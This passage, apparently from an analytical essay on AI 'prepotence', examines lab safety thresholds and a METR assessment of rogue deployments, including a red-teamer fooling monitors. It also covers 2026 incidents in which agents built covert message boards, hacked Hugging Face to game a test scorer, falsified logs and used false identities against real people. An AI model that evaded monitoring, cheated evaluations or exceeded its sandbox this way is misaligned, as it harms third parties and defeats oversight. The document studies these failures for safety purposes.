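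The delay was probably not a response to METR's findings or to the threshold. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. The post treats this as the same delay. If so, Anthropic made the decision before METR had finished its assessment, and at least two weeks before it declared the threshold met.

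The post also criticises the delay as impossible to verify, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can see when training begins. This is a fair objection to treating the delay as evidence of restraint. However, the post accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risks.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Compared with the acceleration, it is small. Suppose that all progress stopped for six weeks and then resumed at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Over a year, Anthropic would still make about 1.7 years' worth of progress at the earlier pace:

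1.9 × 46 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.7

It would have to stop for nearly 25 weeks to bring the year's total back down to one year's worth. The actual delay affects only one model's pretraining, so it should affect overall progress less than in this example.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. During that time it can still use the model for safety and security research, and it decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The wait addresses the cause of the acceleration more directly than the training delay does, but researchers can keep using the previous model, so the company gives up only two weeks of the new model's advantage over the old one.

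Amodei asked Congress to go further by making every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days and by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Such rules would remove the competitive disadvantage of waiting alone, which was Anthropic's main reason for weakening its promise to pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says that even the best practices Anthropic hopes other companies will copy are woefully inadequate.

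He also sees a conflict between the calls for a slower pace and Anthropic's business plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his reading of the October prospectus, he identifies "closing the loop" (using AI to build better AI) as the core of that plan. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its competitors if it did not achieve this. It can want everyone to slow down and refuse to fall behind without contradicting itself, but its own plans then offer little protection if no general slowdown happens.

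### What faster progress means for impact and control

Doubling the rate of progress brings any given level of ability closer, but it does not show what AI would do at that level. A system able to run mines and factories without people that was ten years away at the old rate would be about five years away at the new one. No version of the index can measure whether that system would change the Earth as much as the industrial revolution did. The index mostly covers tasks that a computer can present and grade. Critch and Krueger's technological autonomy would also require abilities in the physical world, where building a factory or testing a material takes time that faster AI research may not save.

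The evidence on impact would be stronger if each generation of models sped up work on the next by more than the last one did. METR measured only one change of pace, which cannot establish that more will follow. It found no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the following 12 months, so it saw a significant risk of further acceleration. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in this conclusion. Mowshowitz extrapolates to full recursive self-improvement within a year, though he calls this naive.

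The assessment describes research that people could still halt. Anthropic's staff were using AI as an assistant, on machines that the company controlled. If Anthropic had stopped using AI for research in October 2026, METR's estimates suggest that its rate of progress would have fallen by 38 per cent, to a little above the earlier rate. That would have been a serious commercial sacrifice, but the company could have made it. The training delay also suggests that people at the company can postpone a major project. Neither example shows whether people could stop an AI system that resisted, because neither involves such a system.

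Faster progress could still weaken people's control by leaving them less time to notice problems. Anthropic warned investors that it might "lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude took on more of its research. Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, which at the pace it estimated would bring as much progress as about 21 weeks at the earlier rate. Anthropic finished training at least one new model during the assessment.

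## Losing control inside a company: METR's 2026 assessment and the July incidents

AI companies use their most capable models internally, often before anyone outside has seen them. In early 2026, METR assessed what such models at four companies could do against their developers' wishes. In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute targeted real people on the internet. These incidents provide a rough check on METR's assessment because in both cases people had to find out what the agents were doing and stop them.

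### Leaving with the weights, or staying inside

Once a model has copied its weights elsewhere (self-exfiltration), its developer can no longer stop it by switching off the company's machines. A model needs its weights to run anywhere else, so companies can guard against this at a small number of points. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), two people must approve access to the weights at Anthropic and OpenAI, so an agent with one employee's permissions would still need another person's approval. Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule in May 2026, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta.

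A rogue deployment gets around this protection because the agents stay on the developer's computers, running without its knowledge or permission. In principle the company can shut those computers down, which makes a rogue deployment easier to stop than an escaped model. But the agents would be close to the company's research and could tamper with the next model or look for a way to reach the weights. The company also has to notice the rogue agents first, and it may miss a few if it already runs huge numbers of agents.

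### What METR found at four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR assessed each company as a whole, not individual models, because an agent's chance of acting unnoticed depends on the company's security as well as the agent's abilities. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

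METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. In one test, METR used 32 strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at identifying which ones worked. 80,000 Hours describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and 5,000 dollars to make as much money as possible. In four runs it made nothing. An escaped model would have to pay for its own chips, so this result is also evidence against a successful escape.

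METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It did find that agents routinely cheated on hard tasks, breaking rules or deceiving people to finish or to appear to have finished. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. Such a model could start a rogue deployment without any aim of surviving, because more computing power would help it complete its task.

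To study opportunity, the METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, and found that an agent could probably set up an unmonitored job large enough to run about one copy of a frontier model. Anthropic fixed problems as he found them. But Rein could plan in private, whereas the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. METR judged that monitors able to read his notes would have caught him almost immediately. Rein estimated that a rogue Claude would go unnoticed for a few days, or at most weeks, after which Anthropic would find and undo most of what it had done.

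METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active company investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to remove in the following months.

This judgement is directly relevant to the unstoppability clause, because if one company can shut down a group of agents, all of humanity certainly can. But METR assumes that the company is already alarmed and trying hard, and bases its judgement largely on the agents' weaknesses in stealth and planning. A drill in which a company tried to remove a real deployment would be stronger evidence.

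METR also had to make concessions to get access. Each company could withdraw without the public finding out, and could have non-public details removed or anonymized. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. Even so, readers cannot tell which of the four companies would have been the easiest place to start a rogue deployment.

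### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a target program by using a particular weakness. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service for installing software.

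*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

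The table combines dates from Wijk and colleagues, from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents |
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the message board, but they advise that the test need not stop |
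| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from agents crashes the service; OpenAI finds signs of a break-in and replaces the service, which erases the messages |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes testing, and agents create a new message board within a day |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
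| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects its agents to the attack |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and others in its family |

Hugging Face detected the attack with a system that uses language models to sort through security alerts. It then fixed the weaknesses the agents had exploited, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions and puts the agents' time inside its systems at roughly two and a half days.

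The agents gained far more access than they used. OpenAI reports that they went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories. But *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a statement that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the tests they were trying to pass.

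Schneier compares the attack to the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet in 1988. Both began as experiments that got out of control. But the worm's copies ran on the machines they infected, while the models behind the Hugging Face attack stayed on OpenAI's computers and sent commands from there. The attack therefore involved neither self-exfiltration nor the kind of self-replication that Palisade demonstrated.

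OpenAI did not know that the agents were working together or what they were doing, but it had started them itself and knew they were running, so this was not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense either. A company searching its computers only for unauthorised agents would have missed them.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues inferred that the agents' main motive was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

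The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Almost all showed interest in the scorer. It was the main motive for around 60 per cent, while roughly 30 per cent mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's account emphasises stealing solutions more, but in both accounts the agents wanted a passing score. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

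These percentages are rough. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

The agents' behaviour is further evidence that they were not trying to survive. Some agreed to experiments that could end their runs, because the results might help others cheat. One agent told another to go ahead with such a test only if it accepted "permadeath". Agents close to the end of their computing budgets also passed their notes to newer agents, which continued the work after the older ones stopped. A project can therefore continue even when none of its agents is trying to survive.

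Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back for ethical reasons. One refused to take part. But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that actually alerted anyone. The agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, and very rarely about hiding from people. Some learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions, but the investigators found only small tests of this, intended for the scorer.

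OpenAI could therefore have learned a lot by reading the agents' reasoning as they worked. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, but it fits METR's finding that monitors able to read an attacker's plans would be hard to evade. The claim is less reassuring about newer models, because OpenAI's own monitors often failed to catch GPT-6 Astra when it was instructed to underperform in secret.

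### How long it took to notice and stop them

METR's judgement in the spring concerned a company that was actively looking for rogue agents, but OpenAI was not looking for them during most of this incident. The discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face came twelve days after the second message board started and ten weeks after the first message appeared.

The agents did not need much stealth to last that long. People at OpenAI saw parts of the activity in May, June and early July, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board when they dealt with the crash in early July. Rein's estimate of days or weeks was for a different company and kind of attack, so it cannot be compared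 directly with how long these agents lasted, but detection depends on how people respond to alerts as well as on whether they receive them.

OpenAI linked the problem to Hugging Face within about a day of treating it as urgent. Finding and stopping all the models took nine days, even though OpenAI owned the machines and wanted the models off. On 20 July, it ended the active ExploitGym tests and deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the research model's family had stopped, but OpenAI later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

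OpenAI's first attempt to deal with the message board had failed for a different reason. Replacing the service on 6 July erased the messages, but the research model had been training while agents used the old board, and OpenAI found that this training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. New agents running on that model soon built another board. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the service. This resembles the danger Gruetzemacher describes, in which people contain a system and restore normal operations without removing the threat. Here the threat returned through behavior retained in the model's weights and through leftover files, and no agent had to hide a copy of itself.

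The agents' cooperation also complicates METR's assessment of their means, because a test of how well one agent plans and hides may underestimate what hundreds could do together. The group was often badly organised, and members sometimes undid one another's work. But Wijk and colleagues think it reached some goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, the group could try risky experiments because the failure of one agent did not end the project.

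### The UK institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident at the end of the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a simulated cyberattack. The institute had deliberately disabled the developers' misuse filters and given the agents internet access, so they did not need to escape to reach the outside world.

In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases whether the action succeeded had depended on someone being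 careful.

The first of these actions took place on 25 July, and the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, the team had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's own systems.

Some effects of the agents' actions remained after they were stopped. One agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The institute had to work with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what the agents had left there.

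The institute could stop its agents far faster than OpenAI could, partly because it had 122 runs to deal with instead of tens of thousands. But it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, so the agents had about three days to act. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. In other runs, agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

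### Which threshold responded

The dangerous ability in both incidents was hacking. OpenAI's framework has a Critical level for cybersecurity, which a model can reach in either of two ways:

- without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems;
- given only a broad goal, it can devise new strategies for attacking well-defended targets and carry them out from start to finish.

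When OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, it promised to take its findings to the bodies that review risks under the framework. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the research model looked very much as if it had met the Critical definition. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, thought a plain reading of the definition supported this. If they were right, OpenAI should have halted the model's development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had reached the Critical level.

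The models may not have met the first part of the definition. Johnson himself pointed out that "all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than the ones the agents exploited. The definition also requires success against many critical systems, but the agents' main victim was one company.

The critics have a better case on the second part. The agents chose their own target and found their own way in, and OpenAI's technical report later said they had attacked "hardened production environments". The threshold describes a single model, but the involvement of hundreds of agents does little to weaken the critics' case, because nearly all of them ran on the same model. Anyone with enough computing power can run many copies of a model, so a threshold that ignored what copies can do together would miss much of the danger.

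OpenAI stopped training and running the research model on 25 July, the day the article appeared. This was much of what a Critical rating would have required, but the company did it in response to the incident. OpenAI did not have to say whether the model had crossed the threshold, so outsiders learned little about where the threshold lies.

Two weeks later, the cybersecurity threshold did prompt action, but for a different model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on new test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent.

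OpenAI said that Astra played no part in exploiting Hugging Face. Its 26 August technical report added that the agents that regained administrator access on 19 July ran on a model from the same family as Astra, but with different later training. The two statements are consistent because those agents targeted OpenAI's own systems after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

The August announcement mentions self-improvement only in passing, as one of the abilities the framework anticipated, and does not mention replication. OpenAI's technical report discusses failures of security, monitoring and training without assigning the models involved to any capability level. This is to be expected, because the framework has no threshold for replication. The attack also revealed little about self-improvement, because agents can break into a company without helping with AI research.

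Long-range autonomy mattered more because OpenAI made some safeguards depend on it, although in 2025 the company had also left it without a published threshold. In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards against misaligned behaviour for an earlier model that it had rated High for cybersecurity. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown it could. Johnson argued that the models behind the Hugging Face attack clearly could, since they had worked for days.

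### Stopping agents that do not resist

People ended both incidents. Hugging Face revoked the agents' access to its systems, and OpenAI and the UK institute stopped the agents on their own machines. No one cut power to a data centre or shut down any part of the internet, and no government had to order anything. The agents were out of their operators' control for a time, but they were far from meeting the unstoppability clause.

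Hugging Face may also have been lucky. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a moment when many of them would run out of budget. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, so nobody knows how the full group would have responded to being locked out.

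The remaining agents did little to regain access when they lost it. One treated the failure as a temporary fault and waited. Another posted on the message board that a login no longer worked. This behavior is consistent with the agents using their access only to get information from Hugging Face that would help them pass a test.

Palisade estimated that an agent needs 30 to 60 minutes to copy a model to a new machine. At that rate, an agent trying to survive could have completed 60 to 120 consecutive rounds of copying in the same two and a half days. This is an upper limit, because the agent would first have had to get past OpenAI's protection of the weights and then find machines with suitable chips. The machines that the agents controlled at Hugging Face processed datasets and may not have been able to run a large model.

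The July incidents did not contradict METR's judgement that a determined company could shut down a rogue deployment, but they did not test it against agents that resisted. A model trying to escape could have started in May, when agents first reached the internet from OpenAI's systems, and would have had about eight weeks before OpenAI made the kind of high-priority effort METR had in mind.

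## How well the tests track prepotence

OpenAI's success in stopping its agents in July 2026 is evidence about a developer's control over its own machines, but not about how much a system could change the world. Most of the other tests are similarly narrow.

### What each test bears on

In the table, a warning is early if it should arrive while people can still act on the danger, and late if the ability or acceleration already exists. "Indirectly" means that a test relates to impact only through the results of faster research.

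| Test or evidence | Impact | Stopping by the developer | Stopping by everyone together | Early or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2023 replication tasks | No | No, because escape was not part of the test | Hardly, because nobody opposed the agents | Early |
| RepliBench | No | Partly, through tasks on stealing weights | Hardly, because the tasks include no active defenders | Early |
| Fudan and Palisade experiments | No | No | A little, because Palisade's copies reached new machines | Late for copying, early for spreading |
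| OpenAI's High level for self-improvement | Indirectly | No | No | Early |
| OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement | Indirectly | No | No | Late, especially if it depends on fivefold progress |
| OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers | Indirectly | Yes, through evasion of monitoring | A little, through one example about countermeasures | Early at tier 2, late at tier 3 |
| Google DeepMind's research levels | Indirectly | No | No | Early if based on ability, late if based on past acceleration |
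| Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels | No | Yes | No | Early |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Indirectly | No | No | Early if forecast, late if observed |
| Anthropic's sabotage threshold | Partly, through the odds of a catastrophe | Yes | A little, because the added risk must be irreversible | Early |
| METR's measurement of Anthropic's speed-up | Indirectly | No | No | Late |
| METR's assessment of four companies | No | Yes | By implication | Early |
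| The July 2026 incidents | No | Yes, for agents that did not resist | By implication | Late for hacking, early for prepotence |

Tests of a developer's control can help to rule out prepotence, but they cannot show that a system is prepotent. If one company can stop a system, everyone together can stop it too, but a system that its developer can no longer stop may still be easy for governments and cloud companies to stop.

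The tests cannot completely rule out prepotence, because the unstoppability clause applies to the transformation as well as to the machine. If a model helped someone release an engineered virus, the epidemic could continue even after the company switched off the model.

### Twofold and fivefold on one scale

Anthropic's and OpenAI's research thresholds both compare the pace of AI progress with a baseline, so they fit roughly on one scale. The table below uses OpenAI's example of a generational improvement, which took about 20 weeks in 2024, and Anthropic's example of a normal year, in which effective compute grows ninefold.

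| Pace of progress | Time for one generational improvement | Growth in effective compute in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 weeks | 9-fold |
| 1.9 times normal (METR's estimate for Anthropic) | 10.5 weeks | 65-fold |
| 2 times normal (Anthropic's threshold) | 10 weeks | 81-fold |
| 5 times normal (OpenAI's lagging indicator) | 4 weeks | 59,000-fold |

The two companies use different baselines, so the rows are not exactly comparable.

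The time between the two alarms depends on how quickly research speeds up. If the pace of progress doubled every year, it would take about 16 months to go from twice the normal pace to five times, and developers would make more than four years' worth of normal progress in that time. OpenAI's indicator also requires the fivefold pace to last for several months. If the pace levelled off at three times normal, the indicator would never trip, even though developers would make three years' worth of normal progress every year.

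Anthropic's threshold is therefore the better early warning, but is also easier to trigger by accident. New training methods may have almost doubled the pace of progress in 2024, but they would be much less likely to increase it fivefold.

### Copying and surviving are not enough

A system could be very good at spreading without being prepotent. Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers), began infecting Windows machines in November 2008. Two months later, estimates of the number infected ranged from about 9 million to 15 million. Microsoft had already released a fix for the main flaw the worm exploited, and a group of companies and researchers took over internet addresses that its makers could have used to send it commands. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reported that nearly a million machines still carried the worm six years later,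 although its makers had abandoned it.

A fall from 9 million machines to 1 million in six years is a net loss of about 3 per cent a month. This rate is rough because the two figures come from different methods, but it shows how slowly software can be removed even when people already know how to remove it.

Conficker survived in the outside world far longer than any AI agent in the experiments described earlier, yet it met neither clause of the definition. The disruption it caused was expensive but far smaller than an industrial revolution. Indifference was also much of the reason it lasted so long. Asghari and his colleagues suggest that some internet providers may not have considered the disabled worm enough of a threat to clean up. As with Emotet, the owners of infected machines could have cleaned, replaced or unplugged them if everyone had wanted the worm gone.

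An AI worm might be harder to remove than Conficker, which could use only the methods its makers had given it. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype from researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions that uses AI models to break into computers, then runs the models on those computers' chips to work out how to infect more. Because such a program can change its methods, closing one flaw would not necessarily stop it. Adaptability helps a worm survive, but does not by itself make its actions consequential. The fast replicator that Critch and Krueger imagine would consume the Earth's physical resources, whereas a program running on other people's computers depends on those people to pay for the electricity.

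Defenders of replication tests can argue that a test is useful even if most models that pass it are not prepotent, as long as it warns people early enough to prepare. Suppose, for illustration, that at the normal pace of progress, models learn to copy themselves two years before they could survive a determined effort to remove them. At twice that pace, the warning comes one year ahead. At five times, it comes less than five months ahead, which is too late for a government that needs six months to prepare.

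Testing whether next year's models can copy themselves will also reveal little, because a model small enough to run on a home computer has already done so. It would be more useful to measure how long copies last when people are trying to delete them.

### Becoming unstoppable without escaping

A system might also become prepotent without copying itself. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025 by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. One of those colleagues, David Krueger, had earlier helped define prepotence.

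The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do more of this work at lower cost, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Losing influence over one institution may also weaken people's influence over others. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies can ignore its citizens, and those companies can use their wealth to influence the government. Eventually people might be unable to regain their influence, even though each step looked reasonable to whoever took it.

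The AI systems in this scenario could fail every replication test. None of them has to steal its weights or hide, because paying customers install all the copies and keep them running.

It is less clear when such a society would meet the unstoppability clause. Dependence alone is not enough, because people must also have lost the practical means to stop or reverse the change. For example, they might no longer know how to run farms and power stations without AI, or automated security might keep them out of the data centres. Critch and Krueger include human enfeeblement among the social conditions that make a catastrophe more likely. They also consider the possibility that humanity could go extinct without ever losing the ability to prevent it, because it never uses that ability.

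The argument for gradual disempowerment rests mostly on incentives, and nobody has observed the final stages of the process. People might keep their influence by owning the automated companies, much as pensioners today have an income without working. But ownership depends on laws and courts to protect it, and Kulveit and his colleagues expect those institutions to become less responsive to people too. The scenario is plausible enough to show that escape and replication are not necessary for prepotence, even if it is not the most likely outcome.

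A system could also become prepotent by persuading people to give up something they could not get back. Persuading them not to want to stop it would not be enough. For example, several governments might hand over control of their armed forces and power grids to AI systems that later refuse orders. Even if everyone then agreed that the decision was a mistake, they could not reverse it. Neither a replication score nor a measure of the speed of AI research would have detected this risk in advance.

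Companies have a reasonable case for focusing on automated research. It could bring forward most of the other dangerous abilities, so monitoring it may be more efficient than monitoring each ability separately. AISI's *Technical primer*, on how AI is being used to build AI, warns that automated research could speed up the development of abilities useful for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a split between observers who see the use of AI in research as the start of a self-improving feedback loop and others who see something more mundane. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so. There is a case for watching research even if the loop can't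 sustain itself, because a one-off doubling of the pace would halve the time before each new ability arrives.

The defence is strongest for technological autonomy and fast replication, which would need systems much more capable than today's. It is weaker for persuasion, because a model might become very persuasive through ordinary progress or training for that purpose without being much use in a laboratory. It hardly covers dependence, because even if AI research stopped tomorrow, businesses and governments would still spend years adopting existing models, and people would keep losing the skills those models replaced.

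Research thresholds also don't distinguish well between dangerous and useful progress, since the same acceleration could bring new medicines. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, notes that crossing the threshold for recursive self-improvement is dangerous only when combined with rogue agents and a lack of human control, neither of which the research thresholds measure.

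### The same model against different opponents

Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines whose action is so "fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene before it is complete. Speed in this sense is relative to whoever is trying to stop the machine.

A model's prospects can therefore change while its weights stay the same. If cheap chips spread to millions of offices, copies have more places to run. If hospitals dismiss the staff who knew how to work without AI, switching AI off would do more harm. Changes can also help defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to deal with flaws in their systems within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. If most organisations did so, an escaped model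 could break into fewer machines. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends investing in security against both cyberattacks and biological threats, which could make people harder to overpower.

Developers usually test a model before release and then sell it for months or years, and people can use an open model indefinitely. An ordinary safety framework has no way to record that the world has become easier to attack since a model was tested.

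One response is to set thresholds low enough to allow for such changes, on the grounds that a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger. Suppose that failing to act on a real danger would do 1,000 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm. Acting is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 0.1 per cent. If the danger is human extinction, most people would put the ratio far higher.

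This is a good argument for caution, but it cannot show that a particular test works. If the ratio is large enough, the argument would justify acting even on an alarm that went off at random. A test is useful only if it goes off more often when danger is near.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. An extra safety review costs little, a six-month pause costs a lot, and shutting down the internet could kill people. Frequent false alarms may also make people less willing to respond. If each one made a government a fifth less likely to act on the next, the government would be about a third as likely to act after five. A low threshold therefore works best if it triggers a mild response, such as closer monitoring, and more drastic measures require stronger evidence.

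Companies have a reason to set their thresholds too high even if they accept the argument. A false alarm mostly hurts the company that raises it, through delayed products and lost customers, whereas failing to detect a prepotent AI would harm the whole world.

### What many systems can do together

Critch and Krueger expect that as soon as one person can delegate a task to one AI system, people will create many systems with the same ability. Most tests examine a single agent, so they can miss what these systems do as a group, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

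Groups can also succeed through sheer numbers. If one agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way into a system, and 700 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99.9 per cent. Copies of the same model often make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower. But this calculation also leaves out communication, which can let agents learn from each other's failures.

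Some of the newer thresholds cover more than a single agent. Anthropic's research threshold concerns the pace of progress across several models, and METR assessed each of the four companies as a whole. These are improvements because they would catch a group of agents doing research or hiding inside one company.

The tests would not catch a danger spread across several companies. Suppose one company's agents manage ports, another's trade commodities and a third's run mines. All three could stay well below the thresholds while together leaving people with little say over the supply of raw materials. The automated economy that Critch and Krueger describe could arise this way.

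### Models that recognise tests

All these tests are harder to interpret if models can tell they are being tested. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's latest figures, which show that in 96 per cent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

Anthropic uses a stricter measure than whether a model considers the possibility that it is being tested. An investigator examines the model's internal workings for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed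 as a result. Without knowing whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, readers cannot tell how to adjust the results.

It is not obvious whether models behave better in tests or in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about what they were expected to do in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising, because one might expect a model to behave best when it thinks someone is watching. Models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were still helpful for comparing models.

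That is encouraging about tests of behaviour, but a model can also deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks models could do this on their own initiative or because a person told them to. A model might do it to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring.

Success is much harder to fake than failure. If a model copies itself to another machine without cheating, it has that ability, whatever it believed about the test. High scores on replication or research tests therefore remain good reasons for concern, while low scores provide less and less reassurance. Lagging indicators, such as how much real research a company's models complete, arrive late but don't depend on how the models behave in an artificial test.

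Bad behaviour in tests also remains informative. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulations. Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it believed the situation was simulated. A model that wrongly decides real people are simulated can harm them, just as a model that does not care about them can.

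### Tests with defenders

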